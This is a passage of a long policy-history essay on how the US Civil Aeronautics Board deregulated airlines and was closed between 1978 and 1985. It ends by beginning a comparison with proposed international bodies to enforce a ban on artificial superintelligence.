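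Employees probably had more to defend than the airlines did. Levine explained that a union could win a wage increase knowing that no cheaper, non-union airline could enter the route and that the Board would let fares cover the cost. Airlines could not spend that money on extra flights to compete with each other, because it had already gone to wages. Pilots were especially well placed, since they were few and essential, and regulation protected them from a large pool of qualified replacements.

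Borenstein and Rose report that studies of wages after 1978 estimated employees' gain from regulation at about 10 to 15 per cent of pay. Colodny told the forum that wages and salaries took 45 cents of every dollar of revenue. If both figures held across the industry, regulation gave employees between 4.5 and 7 cents of each dollar that passengers paid. Some economists think the wage estimates are too low, because most airline workers were still in unions after deregulation and could keep part of the gain for years.

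If interests drive policy, unions with that much at stake should have fought hard. But the Hoover essay reports that the Air Line Pilots Association had no full-time lobbyist on its staff. McDonnell speculated that the unions expected the airlines to lobby for them. That would have been a reasonable plan while the airlines agreed with one another, but United's endorsement had already divided them.

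At the forum, a representative of the Machinists, the union for airline mechanics, said the union accepted "responsible regulatory reform" but flatly opposed the current proposal, and demanded protection for workers' jobs. Kennedy replied that he had tried to work with them on the bill but they had refused to make any recommendations. By October the Senate committee had added compensation and hiring rights for workers who lost their jobs. Union pressure may have helped win these terms, but the unions had lost the chance to shape the bill from the start.

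### The problem of timing

If the airlines had earned 12 per cent only once in twenty-five years, their returns had been disappointing since the early 1950s. Yet they defended regulation throughout the 1950s and 1960s, and Congress left it alone, so low profits alone can't explain why the system collapsed in the late 1970s. The changes around 1970 fit the dates better. Load factors fell to new lows, and the Board responded with measures that were hard to defend in public.

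Trucking is a harder case for the theory. Federal regulation similarly kept trucking prices up, but trucking firms did not compete away all the gains. Borenstein and Rose cite estimates that regulation gave firms carrying small shipments rents of about 15 per cent of their revenue. Those firms had a lot to lose, and the Teamsters' union was a stronger opponent of deregulation than the pilots. Congress still loosened the controls on trucking in 1980, less than two years after it passed the airline law.

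## Where the explanations conflict and what the record shows

The four explanations can all be true. A chairman can act on economists' evidence because a president has appointed him and the airlines are too divided to stop him. The accounts conflict only where someone claims that one cause set off the others or would have been enough without them. Descriptions of the best-known book on the subject, by Derthick and Quirk, also differ. The publisher's summary credits the regulatory commissions with taking the initiative, while McDonnell says the book is about politicians who held hearings and rebuked captured regulators.

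### The order of events

| Date | The Board | Congress and the White House | Courts, studies and press |
|---|---|---|---|
| May–Sept 1974 | Refuses Continental's Denver–San Diego application again | Ford's officials start work on regulatory reform | *Washington Star* reports Timm's Bahamas trip |
| Oct–Dec 1974 | Raises charter fares; Timm sets up Pulsifer's group | Kennedy holds hearings on charter fares | Federal Trade Commission chairman publicises California's low fares |
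| Jan–June 1975 | Robson replaces Timm and proposes a trial of open entry | Kennedy's main hearings | |
| July–Dec 1975 | Pulsifer's group recommends ending the controls | Ford sends his bill to Congress | Appeals court overturns the Denver–San Diego refusals |
| Jan–June 1976 | All five members endorse deregulation | Kennedy's final report; Cannon's first hearings | |
| Jan–June 1977 | Allows deep discounts | Cannon and Kennedy combine their bills | GAO estimates the cost to passengers |
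| June–Dec 1977 | Kahn becomes chairman and allows more discounts | Senate committee approves a bill; Congress frees air cargo | |
| April 1978 | | Senate votes 83 to 9 | |
| Summer 1978 | Opens Midway to all qualified airlines; adopts a fare zone | | |
| Sept–Oct 1978 | | House votes 363 to 8; Carter signs the Act | |

The economists Noll and Owen, in *What Makes Reform Happen?* (1983), wrote that the Board and some other agencies led the way on reform, several years before Congress and the executive branch supported it. This overstates the Board's lead on airlines. Ford sent his bill to Congress six months before the Board endorsed deregulation, and his officials had been working on reform since before Timm set up the staff study.

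The Board, however, changed what passengers could buy before Congress did. At the end of 1977, when discount tickets were already on sale, the House subcommittee had still not begun rewriting the bills before it, according to the Heritage Foundation. The only airline deregulation law Congress had passed by then was the Air Cargo Deregulation Act of 1977, which substantially reduced the Board's power over freight, according to the encyclopedia article *Civil Aeronautics Board*.

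These dates contradict some popular claims. Kahn's arrival and GAO's estimate both came after the members' endorsement, so neither can have started the Board's conversion. The Board also was not simply carrying out instructions from Congress, which had given it none on passenger fares or routes.

The dates are less useful for the second half of 1974, when the White House group, Kennedy's first hearings and Timm's study all began. Whichever came first, it probably did not cause the other two. Alan Altshuler, in a chapter with the same title as Derthick and Quirk's book, argues that after the 1973 oil crisis policymakers were desperate to reduce inflation but had few ways to do it without causing harm elsewhere. Nobody expected regulatory reform to lower prices much, but economists agreed that it would help a little without damaging the economy. That would explain why a Republican White House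 and a Democratic senator took up the subject at the same time. It explains Timm's study less well, since he had raised fares and was by then trying to survive a scandal.

### Whether another chairman would have done the same

The Board's policy changed sharply after Robson replaced Timm, but inflation, the scandal and the hearings all arrived at about the same time. It is therefore hard to separate the effect of the man from the effect of the moment. Continental's attempt to fly between Denver and San Diego is a cleaner test, because the law, the route and the main applicants stayed the same for years while the members voted on it again and again. The D.C. Circuit's *Continental Air Lines, Inc. v. Civil Aeronautics Board* (1975), the judgment that ended the dispute, sets out the history. (The D.C. Circuit is the federal appeals court in Washington that hears many challenges to agency decisions.)

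In January 1967 United applied to fly nonstop on several routes from San Diego, and the Board later invited other airlines to compete for them. In September 1969 the Board's hearing judge recommended Western and Continental for the Denver route. Western already carried most of the passengers on flights that stopped in Phoenix. The judge expected at least 100,000 passengers in 1970, which he thought was a cautious figure.

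In April 1970 the Board admitted only Western, by three votes to two. It confirmed the decision by the same margin in March 1971, after calculating that competition would leave Western with a loss of $84,000 that year. The Board then found it had used traffic figures for the wrong period. With the correct figures Western would roughly break even, so the Board sent the case back to the hearing judge, who now forecast that Western would earn $417,000 in 1972 even with competition from Continental.

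In December 1972 three members called that forecast too optimistic, cut the expected traffic for 1973 by 29,000 passengers, and refused Continental again. By the end of that month, traffic on the route already exceeded their forecast for a year later. In May 1974, with Timm as chairman, the Board conceded that competition would be profitable but still refused, by two votes to one, citing the poor state of the industry and the fuel shortage. By then Western was planning more nonstop flights than the two airlines together had proposed, so adding a second airline need not have increased fuel use.

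If one member had voted differently in 1970, Continental would have had its route without a new law or a scandal, so it mattered a great deal who sat on the Board. But the two dissenters, Murphy and Minetti, argued that this route had enough passengers for two airlines, which assumes that the Board should decide. Another member like them would have made the Board a more generous regulator. Robson went much further by persuading the members to ask Congress to take the decision away from them.

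Weingast asked why deregulation came in 1978 and not in 1968. Some of the conditions for it already existed in 1968. Levine had published his comparison of Californian and interstate fares in 1965, and Noll and Owen date the first critics on the Board's staff to the mid-1960s. President Kennedy had sent Congress a bill in 1962 to increase competition in surface transport, though Altshuler recounts that it never got out of committee in either house.

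Weingast's answer is that reform had no audience. Altshuler adds, as one reason, that the economy was booming and inflation was low in the 1960s, so politicians could treat the waste caused by regulation as affordable. Voters who wanted something from regulators wanted more protection for their health, their safety and the environment.

If Robson had become chairman in 1968, he could have commissioned the same staff study and perhaps won some route cases by a vote. But no president would have been pressing for reform, and members who feared political retribution for opposing reform in 1976 would have had more reason to fear retribution for supporting it in 1968.

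If Timm had stayed on, Cannon could have kept citing the Board as his expert authority against the reformers, and Congress would probably have passed something milder and later. But Ford was unlikely to keep him and was already preparing a bill, so any replacement would at least have had to accept reform. Other Republicans therefore deserve some of Robson's credit. Reason's *Freedom in the Skies 1979–1989* argues that Robson, Ford and Ford's Transportation Secretary, William Coleman, deserve perhaps half of the credit that usually goes to Kennedy and Kahn. A different Ford appointee would probably have let fares fall, but it is much less certain that he would have won five votes for giving up the Board's powers.

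### How far the old law would stretch

If the Board could open routes under the 1938 law, did it need Congress? The legal difficulty was permissive entry, which allowed an airline to serve a route without requiring it to. The law reserved certificates for services that the public convenience and necessity required, so an airline already on the route could argue that an optional service was not a necessity.

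Airlines readily sued the Board. *Delta Air Lines Inc v. Civil Aeronautics Board* (1977) concerned nonstop flights between Miami and Los Angeles. The Board had spent nearly ten years deciding which airline should compete with National, the only airline on the route. National then challenged the award, arguing in part that the Board had not complied with a 1975 energy conservation law. Pan American, which the hearing judge had recommended, also sued, and Delta claimed priority because it had merged with another airline. Airlines that fought this hard over one award could be expected to fight a policy of admitting every airline.

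The judgment in Continental's case gave the reformers one strong precedent. The Justice Department had filed a brief on Continental's side, and the court set aside the Board's refusals. The judges found no general presumption in favour of competition, because some routes were too small to support two airlines, but they held that the Act required the Board to admit a competitor where there was enough traffic. They relied partly on the Board's own early decisions, one of which described a "strong, although not conclusive, presumption in favor of competition" on busy routes. On this reading, Browne and Timm had departed from the law as earlier members understood it, which gives some support to Edwin Colodny's claim that the problem was how the Board had administered the statute.

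The judgment would have helped Kahn's Board defend new competition between large cities. It would have helped much less on quieter routes, or where five airlines wanted a route that could support two. The judges had treated the amount of traffic as the main question, and permissive entry was designed to avoid that question.

The courts had little time to settle the matter before Congress did. The D.C. Circuit heard argument in *Braniff Airways, Inc. v. Civil Aeronautics Board* (1978), on petitions by five airlines against the Board, in January and ruled in July. The Board decided the Midway case that summer, and Carter signed the Act in October.

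Even if all of Kahn's decisions had survived in court, a later Board could have undone much of his work. Discount fares were the most vulnerable, because new members could have resumed suspending them and withdrawn the policy statement that created the fare zone. Certificates were harder to take away, since the Board could revoke one only if the airline defied its orders, but it could still alter or suspend them.

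Refusing further applicants would have been harder to justify after the 1975 ruling. The judges had said that a fundamental change of doctrine needed a reasoned explanation. They also thought that refusing a competitor merely because existing service was adequate would conflict with the Act. But a Board that wanted to keep airlines out could have relied on delay again, without announcing a policy. Continental and the Justice Department suspected an undeclared freeze on new routes, and the judges declined to rule on it because the Board had never admitted it. Continental had waited fifteen months for an answer to its last petition alone.

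Congress removed most of this uncertainty by changing the Board's instructions. The 1938 law, as re-enacted in 1958, had called for "competition to the extent necessary". *Public Law 95-504* (1978), the text of the Act, called for a system "relying on actual and potential competition" to determine the variety, quality and price of air services, and for the encouragement of new airlines. The word "potential" matters for permissive entry because even an unused certificate now served a purpose Congress had approved.

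The Board could therefore begin deregulation alone, but it could not guarantee that the policy would last. An airline deciding whether to buy aircraft for a new route needed to know that the next chairman would not reverse the policy, so the politicians mattered more here than the dates alone suggest.

### Trucks, telephones and television

Two other federal agencies loosened their controls in the same period. The Interstate Commerce Commission (ICC) had regulated railways since the nineteenth century, and trucking since the 1930s, when competition from trucks threatened the railways' protected prices. Weingast describes how Congress defended this arrangement after the Justice Department attacked the bureaus through which carriers jointly set their rates. A 1948 law exempted the bureaus from the antitrust laws.

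Noll and Owen say that the ICC changed its position on trucking before Congress did, as the Board had on airlines, and that Carter appointed academics to both agencies. The businesses that paid for freight put little pressure on the ICC to change. Altshuler explains that the largest of them could escape regulated rates by running their own trucks or hiring them under contract, and farm shippers had an exemption. The remaining customers were smaller and poorly placed to campaign. Trucking firms had also kept much of the kind of profit that airlines competed away, so the loss of such profits cannot have been essential to deregulation.

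In the late 1960s the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) let competitors into the telephone business but kept them out of television, under the same members and the same president. Weingast attributes the difference to the courts.

In 1955 the FCC backed a rule by AT&T, the telephone monopoly, that barred customers from attaching other companies' equipment to its phones. The case concerned the Hush-a-Phone, which fitted over the mouthpiece to reduce background noise. An appeals court overturned the decision the next year, and the FCC followed that precedent in 1968 when it allowed a device that connected telephones to mobile radios. Broadcasters faced a similar threat from cable companies, which had begun importing distant stations' signals. In 1965 and 1966 the FCC forbade such imports in the hundred largest television markets. Cable companies sued, and the courts upheld the commission.

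In 1971 the FCC let new companies sell specialised long-distance services, expecting AT&T to keep ordinary calls. A few years later one of them, MCI, began offering what amounted to ordinary long-distance calls, and the FCC tried to stop it. The D.C. Circuit ruled that the FCC could not protect a monopoly without showing that the public benefited, much as it had told the Board in Continental's case. AT&T lobbied Congress for help in 1976 and 1977 but did not get it. After that the FCC largely stopped resisting competition.

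Weingast's explanation accounts for the timing better than the outcome. By 1983, according to Noll and Owen, the FCC was proposing to license more television stations and to allow satellite broadcasts directly to homes. Those proposals came from research by the FCC's own staff, so their origin looks more like the Pulsifer report than a defeat in court.

Judges forced the FCC to allow competition in long-distance calls. They had less to do with the Board's change of position, since Robson proposed his experiment with open entry before they ruled for Continental, but they did make it harder for the Board to return to its old policy.

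### Which conditions mattered

The most important condition for the Board's reform seems to have been that Congress stopped protecting the old system. Controls in other industries lasted while congressional committees defended them, as they did for trucking in 1948 and for the broadcasters, who had a powerful ally in Senator John Pastore. Controls weakened when Congress declined to rescue regulated firms such as AT&T. This supports a modest form of the political explanation. Politicians did not have to design or lead the reform, but the Board could hardly have gone as far as it did if Cannon had been determined to stop it.

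Some members also had to be willing to act, and the Denver case suggests that changing one or two votes could greatly affect particular routes. Robson turned a dispute about routes into a recommendation to Congress, and Kahn made the reform faster and more complete.

The importance of the economists' evidence is harder to judge. Levine, a participant who had produced some of it, thought the Californian and Texan results were "probably indispensable" for persuading sceptics that a system which seemed to work was failing the public. His view is plausible. Without that evidence, the Board might still have admitted more airlines on busy routes, as the 1975 judgment required, but it would have had much more trouble arguing that nobody should be choosing the airlines.

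Timm's disgrace, United's defection and the growing economy of 1977 and 1978 all helped, but none of them looks essential. The same is true of low airline profits, given what happened in trucking.

This ranking rests on very few cases, and they are not independent. Airlines, trucks and telephones were all industries in the same country in the same decade, with the same inflation and many of the same economists. Levine mentions others, such as stockbrokers' commissions and farm price supports, but the controls came down in those cases too. Finding out whether good evidence and political support are usually enough would require studying agencies that had both and kept their controls. Trucking does show that low profits are not a necessary condition, but four cases that share a condition cannot show that it is necessary, because a fifth might lack it.

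## How the Board was closed, 1978 to 1985

Congress could have made flying cheaper without abolishing the Board. Early in 1978 the agency cost about $22 million a year to run, according to the Heritage Foundation, while GAO had estimated that its controls cost passengers at least $1.4 billion a year. Lifting the controls would have delivered almost all of the saving even if the Board had stayed open to license airlines and pay subsidies. The reformers had spent years campaigning against the controls, and their bills had left the agency in place, but the 1978 Act ended both the controls and the agency.

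### Who proposed the closure

President Ford's own bill would have kept the Board, although one account says he proposed abolishing it in February 1975. In the file at the Gerald R. Ford Presidential Library, his officials describe giving the Board new duties, such as stating a reason whenever it dismissed an application, and concede that the bill was far from allowing free entry. Ford proposed another bill days before he left office. Its text, in the library's *Aviation Act of 1977* (1977), again amended the 1958 law and left the Board to use its powers under a new statement of policy. In February 1975, Ford's administration supported looser controls at the opening of Kennedy's hearings, and someone may later have turned that into a plan to close the Board.

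The Senate's reformers did not propose closing the Board either. The bill that Cannon's committee approved in October 1977 would have given it new work, including ruling by 1 March each year on the routes that airlines wanted to add and deciding how much service small towns were entitled to. In April 1978 the full Senate voted on an expiry date for the bill's programme of automatic entry, rather than for the Board. The programme would let airlines add a few routes without proving a need for them, and Senator George McGovern wanted to make it an experiment ending on 30 June 1985. The Senate rejected his amendment by 72 votes to 21, according to Voteview's *95th Congress > Senate > Vote 756* (1978).

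The idea of closing the Board came from the House. According to Samuel's history for Reason, Representative Elliott Levitas of Georgia added a sunset clause, a provision that ends a power or an agency on a set date unless the legislature acts, because he wanted to kill the airline bill. Levitas favoured regulation and expected his colleagues to reject a bill that abolished the agency. Kahn opposed the clause because he feared they would. Few members debated it, since most assumed that the committee that reconciles the two chambers' bills would take it out. Samuel thinks it survived "apparently by accident".

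Levitas's motive is less certain than this account suggests. In October 1977 he introduced his own airline bill, which the Heritage Foundation called weaker than its rivals. By March 1978 he was one of four sponsors of H.R. 11145, the House committee's main reform bill. The Transportation Secretary thanked him by name for his work on it in *Statement of Brock Adams, Secretary, U.S. Department of Transportation* (1978). Samuel could well be right, since a member may sponsor a bill to weaken it and Levitas came from the home state of Delta Air Lines. But Samuel was writing ten years later and named no witness.

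### What Kahn told the House

Levine's version is hard to reconcile with Samuel's. Levine wrote in 1981 that the Board had actively promoted "its own sunset in 1985", citing as evidence 65 pages of Kahn's testimony to the House aviation subcommittee. Kahn gave that testimony at the hearings on H.R. 11145, which the U.S. House of Representatives' *Aviation regulatory reform* (1978) dates to 6 and 7 March 1978.

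Kahn may well have told the subcommittee that the country would not always need the Board. He is much less likely to have endorsed closing it in 1985, because the bill before him does not seem to have provided for that. Adams went through the bill part by part at the same hearings, saying what the administration liked and what it wanted to change, and never mentioned a date for closing the Board. He complained that the bill gave the Board too much discretion over new entry, but he also asked Congress to widen its power to grant exemptions and to clarify its authority over charters. A cabinet secretary who wanted less regulation would hardly have overlooked a clause abolishing the regulator, so Levitas probably added the clause later, while the committee was rewriting the bill.

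If so, the two accounts are compatible, because Kahn could have thought that the Board should eventually be abolished and still have opposed a clause that put the bill at risk. Levine, who joined the Board that year, may also have been describing what its leaders said after the Act passed. In either case, the testimony is weak evidence that the Board asked for the closing date it was given.

### A rushed conference

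After both chambers had passed their bills, the chairmen of the two transport committees refused to start the conference unless Carter promised to sign an unrelated bill to help airports and airlines deal with aircraft noise. On 27 September 1978 his aides Moore and Eizenstat advised him in *Airline deregulation and noise meeting* (1978) to agree, although his budget office and economic advisers wanted him to refuse. In return, they wanted him to insist that the conference finish the following week, and to press for the most competitive provisions possible and the Senate's terms on compensating workers who lost their jobs. They did not mention the closure of the Board in the memo or in the talking points they wrote for him.

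Carter agreed, and the House and Senate both approved the final text on 14 October (Library of Congress, 2022). The noise bill then failed, and Carter signed a later version in 1980. The airlines' trade association, Airlines for America, writes that the House members agreed to adopt the Senate's version of the deregulation bill. The sunset clause must have been an exception, since it came from the House.

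The conference finished within seventeen days of that memo and could easily have let through a clause that few members had considered. But whatever Levitas intended by his clause, the detailed plan that went with it was deliberate. The Act ended the Board's powers in stages and named the departments that would inherit several of its duties. It also required the Board to send Congress a review of the new system by the start of 1984, including its opinion on whether the public interest required the Board to continue after 1 January 1985.

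The sunset clause helped the reformers because the Board would close unless its defenders passed a new law to save it. Under an ordinary law, the Board would have stayed open until a majority voted to close it, and a hostile committee could have blocked that vote. Weingast's model of committee power suggests how much this mattered, since a committee that could stop any bill could now help the reformers by refusing to act.

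### What ended and what had no successor

GAO's *The Civil Aeronautics Board Should Expand Its Sunset Planning* (1980) sets out the timetable. The Board would lose most of its authority over domestic routes on 31 December 1981 and its authority over domestic fares on 1 January 1983. It would close on 1 January 1985 unless Congress decided otherwise.

GAO sent this report as a letter to the Board's chairman, Marvin Cohen, on 4 January 1980. GAO was mainly concerned that the 1978 Act did not mention many duties the government might still need to perform after 1984. The Board enforced parts of many laws that had little to do with aviation. For example, it policed the credit cards that airlines issued under the Consumer Credit Protection Act and, under the election laws, controlled how much credit airlines could extend to political candidates.

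Congress could not simply substitute another agency's name in the law. The Federal Trade Commission was the obvious choice to take over most of the Board's consumer protection work, but the law barred it from regulating airlines. Congress would have to amend both the consumer credit law and the commission's own statute. If Congress transferred a duty without the Board's detailed regulations, the new agency would probably have to issue them again, which required at least thirty days' notice and usually took much longer. Airlines might have no enforceable obligations in the meantime.

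Other protections would disappear two years before the Board did. Airlines had to file tariffs, which listed their fares and conditions of travel. The Board had used the tariffs to make airlines state how they would choose which passengers to leave behind on an oversold flight and how much they would pay them. Its power to require tariffs ended on 1 January 1983, along with its control of fares. Unless it rewrote the oversales rule as a regulation before then, passengers would lose the protection that Kahn had made his first project as chairman.

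On 29 October 1979 the Board had already set up six task forces to plan for its closure. Five dealt with work that would move to other agencies, and one with shutting down the control of routes and fares. They were to count the jobs attached to each function, record which were vacant, and get the receiving agencies to agree on how many posts they would take. GAO criticized them for concentrating on staff. The leader of the consumer protection group told GAO's auditors that he was identifying the people who did this work, and was not addressing which laws should move or where.

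This looks like what William Niskanen's theory predicts, with officials looking after their own posts before the public's protections. A more charitable explanation is that the Board could find places for staff on its own, while moving a statutory duty required Congress. But the Board could at least have drafted the legislation, as GAO urged it to.

### Cohen, McKinnon and the staff

Cohen chaired the Board from Kahn's departure until 1981. President Reagan then appointed Dan McKinnon, a San Diego broadcaster, who served until the Board closed. The agency lost its powers and then shut down on the dates Congress had set in 1978.

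When the House passed its bill in September 1978, Carter welcomed it as taking decisions away from "five regulators and 800 Government bureaucrats". About five weeks later he wrote to thank the same people, calling the Board's coming closure an event of "historic significance", in which a regulator would deregulate its industry and then "terminate its existence when it has become unnecessary". He added that the government would go on regulating airline competition, protecting passengers and subsidising small towns "for as long into the future as any of us can see". Both statements were accurate, because he expected the agency to close and much of its work to continue.

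The law that Congress passed to complete the closure largely fulfilled his promise to people whose work continued. When a function moved, its staff, records, property and unspent money moved with it. The White House budget office would settle disputes between the Board and the departments taking over. Managers who transferred could have the Board's assessments of their performance counted towards their pay. Staff who had worked only on domestic routes and fares had no such guarantee, because their work had ended by the beginning of 1983 and no department was taking it over.

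### The 1984 law

GAO repeated its warning in March 1984, nine months before the Board was due to close. In *The Future of the Civil Aeronautics Board's Consumer Protection Functions* (1984), it told a House subcommittee that the 1978 Act neither preserved nor transferred the Board's consumer rules. The people GAO interviewed from airlines, trade associations, state agencies and consumer groups generally agreed that a new law was needed. In June, GAO's *Legislation Needed To Clarify Future of Consumer Protection and Federal Preemption* (1984) also raised the question of federal preemption, which stops states from regulating airlines.

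Airlines had good reason to want legislation. If federal consumer rules lapsed and states could write their own, an airline flying from New York to California might have had to obey several sets of rules on the same trip. The airlines had mostly opposed deregulation in 1977, but by 1984 they and the consumer groups shared an interest in an orderly transfer.

Congress was no longer debating whether to close the Board. The subcommittee's hearings that February and March were about the procedures the Department of Transportation would follow after closure, as the full title of the U.S. House of Representatives' *Review of airline deregulation and sunset of the Civil Aeronautics Board* (1984) shows. The House committee that considered the closing bill concentrated on keeping flights to particular cities, including some in Alaska, according to the U.S. House of Representatives' *H.R. 5297, Civil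 Aeronautics Board Sunset* (1984).

The resulting *Civil Aeronautics Board Sunset Act of 1984* became law on 4 October, less than three months before the Board closed. Most of the transfers it ordered took effect on 1 January 1985. The table compares its terms with the plan in the 1978 Act.

| Function | Plan in the 1978 Act | Result after the 1984 law |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing airlines for domestic routes | Mostly ends on 31 December 1981 | Already over |
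| Controlling domestic fares | Ends on 1 January 1983 | Already over |
| Subsidising service to small towns | Moves to Transportation | As planned |
| Regulating international service | Moves to Transportation, which consults the State Department | As planned |
| Approving mergers and shared directors | Moves to Justice | Moves to Transportation, ends in 1989 |
| Approving agreements between airlines | Moves to Justice | Moves to Transportation; domestic part ends in 1989 |
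| Protecting consumers | No successor | Moves to Transportation |
| Setting domestic mail rates | Moves to the Postal Service | As planned, except within Alaska until 1989 |

Congress dealt with GAO's main worry in one sentence, which gave Transportation every power under the aviation law that the Act had not ended or sent elsewhere. The most important of these for passengers was the power to act against unfair and deceptive practices. Congress also listed and transferred the Board's duties under other laws, including those on consumer credit, election campaigns and animal welfare. A separate section kept the Board's existing orders, rules and permits in force, so that Transportation would not have to reissue them all.

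Some details show how much the old system had depended on the Board. Once airlines no longer filed tariffs, their conditions of travel became part of an ordinary contract with the passenger, so Congress allowed them to refer on the ticket to terms set out elsewhere. Congress also ordered the Department of Transportation to keep collecting figures on how many passengers flew between each pair of cities, which were needed to measure the effects of deregulation. The Federal Aviation Administration, which regulates safety, had issued an interim rule in 1978 to deal with questions that the Act and the Board's coming closure raised for its own regulations. It was still extending that rule on 4 January 1985, days after the Board closed, in *Special Federal Aviation Regulation No. 38 Certification and Operating Requirements* (1985).

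The biggest change from the 1978 plan was in who would take over the Board's power to approve mergers. Congress had originally chosen the Justice Department, which had supported competition for years and had backed Continental in the Denver case. The 1984 law gave the power to the Transportation Department instead, by replacing the word "Justice" with "Transportation". The Secretary of Transportation had to report by July 1987 on whether to keep the power, which would expire on 1 January 1989 unless Congress renewed it.

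In 1986 the Transportation Department approved TWA's purchase of Ozark and Northwest's purchase of Republic, although the Justice Department objected to both. TWA and Ozark had both used St Louis as a hub, the airport where an airline concentrates its connecting flights, and Northwest and Republic had both used Minneapolis. Passengers in the two cities lost much of the competition that deregulation was meant to give them, partly because Congress had transferred the Board's power to approve airline mergers to Transportation.

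### Whether the Board abolished itself

Carter's description of the Board as an agency that moved to end its own existence has been influential, and Levine's article gave it scholarly support. Much of it is accurate. The Board asked Congress to take away its main powers, and it had stopped using many of them before the law removed them. It began planning for closure a year after the Act passed. Its leaders also had six years to ask Congress for a reprieve, and the review due in 1984 gave them a formal opportunity to argue for one.

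However, the Board did not propose the sunset clause, and Kahn, who was its chairman at the time, opposed it. No agency can repeal the statute that created it, so the decision belonged to Congress. The record supports only the narrower claim that the Board asked to give up its controls and then cooperated with a closure that a congressman had proposed for his own reasons. That is still unusual, and it goes against what Niskanen predicted about officials whose mandate is under threat, although most of the staff who might have fought the closure had reason to expect jobs elsewhere.

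Samuel writes that Congress "simply abolished" a major regulatory agency for the first time. This is true of the Board as an institution and of its control over domestic routes and fares, but misleading about the rest of its work, most of which moved to a cabinet department along with its staff and rules. The important change for passengers came earlier, when airlines became free to choose their domestic routes from 1982 and their fares from 1983. A traveller would have noticed no difference when the Board closed on 1 January 1985.

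Closing the Board made the reform harder to reverse. While the Board existed, Congress could have restored its powers with a short amendment, and the Board would have had the offices and some of the staff to use them. After 1984, anyone who wanted to bring back the controls also had to design a new regulator. Moving the Board's remaining functions to the Department of Transportation also separated them from the system for controlling fares and routes, which the department did not need to pay subsidies or enforce the rules on oversold flights.

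### Fares, failures and the case for new controls

LegiStorm's *The Changing Airline Industry* (1981) reports that in July 1981 GAO thought it was too early to say whether deregulation had succeeded, because it would not be complete until 1985. More evidence was available by the tenth anniversary of deregulation. Reason reported that US airlines carried 447 million passengers in 1987, up from 240 million a decade earlier. It also cited a February 1988 Federal Trade Commission estimate that lower fares had saved travellers more than $100 billion since deregulation, or $10 billion to $12 billion a year.

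The increase in passengers is weaker evidence than it looks, because it works out at a little over 6 per cent a year and air travel had been growing quickly for decades under the Board. The estimate of savings is more useful because it compares actual fares with what regulated fares would have been, but it depends on guessing what the Board would have done. It is much higher than GAO's estimate for 1969 to 1974, partly because prices and traffic had both risen a great deal. *Reason* is a libertarian magazine and was celebrating a victory for its own views, so it had no incentive to look for flaws in either figure.

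The airlines' fears were partly justified. Braniff added many new routes as soon as the Act allowed and stopped flying in May 1982. Continental filed for bankruptcy in September 1983 and cut its workers' pay sharply. Deregulation was not the only cause, since recession and high fuel prices also hurt airlines in those years. But under the old system the Board would probably have arranged a merger or a fare increase before a trunk carrier collapsed. In 1978 Moore and Eizenstat had told Carter that airline workers were benefiting from competition and that the government would probably not need the compensation scheme for those who lost their jobs. They were too optimistic, although the industry employed more people ten years later than in 1978.

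Of the eight airlines whose positions in the 1977 debate over the bill are known, only United, American and Southwest still had their own names after 2013. National merged into Pan American in 1980, Western into Delta in 1987 and TWA into American in 2001. Eastern, whose president had warned that only a few powerful airlines would survive, shut down in 1991. Allegheny, which had said that the richest airlines would crush it, renamed itself USAir and bought PSA, the Californian airline whose low fares had done much to discredit the Board. It merged with American in 2013.

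Small towns did better than opponents of reform had expected because Congress kept subsidising their flights. The guarantee of service was meant to last ten years, but Congress extended it. Levine reported in 1981 that the subsidised flights already matched demand much more closely than under the old system. Medium-sized cities, which Senator Inouye had worried about more, had no such protection, and some lost direct flights as airlines routed passengers through hubs.

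Critics who want controls back can therefore point to several of Inouye's predictions. After years of mergers, four airlines carry about four-fifths of domestic passengers. One airline often dominates a hub and can charge more there. Newcomers may struggle to get gates or take-off times at busy airports, and frequent-flyer schemes encourage passengers to stay with the largest carrier. When the Board adopted permissive entry, it relied on the theory that the threat of new competition keeps fares down. These conditions cast doubt on that theory, and economists have since found that an airline already flying a route holds fares down much more than one that might start. Critics conclude that air travel is closer to a public utility than the reformers believed, and that the government should limit fares at hubs dominated by one airline and require airlines to serve smaller cities.

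The remedy is the weak part of this argument. The Board controlled routes and fares for forty years, and evidence from California and Texas suggests that it kept fares high and protected established airlines. Blocking mergers and opening airports to more airlines would address concentration more directly, without requiring anyone to approve fares. Fare limits at a few hubs are easier to defend, but officials would again have to decide what price was fair, and the dominant airline would have a strong incentive to influence them.

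Delays brought the most complaints in the 1980s, but these complaints did not bring back the Board either. James Gattuso argued in Reason that cheap fares had filled airports and an air traffic control system that the 1978 Act had left in government hands. He argued that renewed controls would shorten the queues only by raising prices until fewer people could afford to fly. Kahn, reviewing a federal commission's 1993 report on the airlines' troubles, quoted its observation that almost everything an airline does with a plane needs a federal controller's approval. People who accepted this diagnosis wanted more runways and better traffic control, which a new Board could not have provided.

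The politics had also changed. Ten years after the Act, tens of millions of people were used to cheap fares, and many would have complained to any politician who proposed letting a regulator raise fares. The surviving airlines had rebuilt their networks around the freedom to choose routes, so they too stood to lose if regulation returned.

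## Proposed bodies to enforce an AI ban and how they would end

The Board closed because Congress had written an end date into law and did not remove it. The main published proposals for an AI ban set no such date, and either tie the ban's end to a condition or leave it open. Most target artificial superintelligence (ASI), roughly meaning AI that far surpasses people at almost all intellectual work.

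No existing body has the power to enforce an AI ban. In November 2026, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked governments at a summit in Barbados to "begin discussions" on a framework for managing AI risks (dpa-AFX, *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework*). He wanted it agreed by the following year and backed by independent oversight (The Brussels Times, *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks*), but such a framework would not necessarily ban anything. The same month, about a hundred protesters outside OpenAI's San Francisco headquarters were still calling for a US-China treaty prohibiting superintelligence (HeadTopics, *Manifestations Stop The AI Race*).

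National bodies have little more power. A guest commentary published by RUSI, a British defence think tank, says the UK's AI Security Institute can evaluate a company's models only if the company agrees. In the United States, an order President Trump signed in June 2026 lets developers share models with the government before release, but ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* describes that process as voluntary too. Global News' *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed in U.S. as rogue agent concerns ramp up* quotes Trump telling the UN General Assembly in September that his country "rejects any attempt to construct a globalist scheme to control AI".

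### A treaty run by two governments

The most detailed design comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group that has long warned that superintelligence could kill everyone. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains fifteen treaty articles with commentary on each. Earlier, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) proposed a moratorium on dangerous AI development that borrowed from the treaties on nuclear and chemical weapons.

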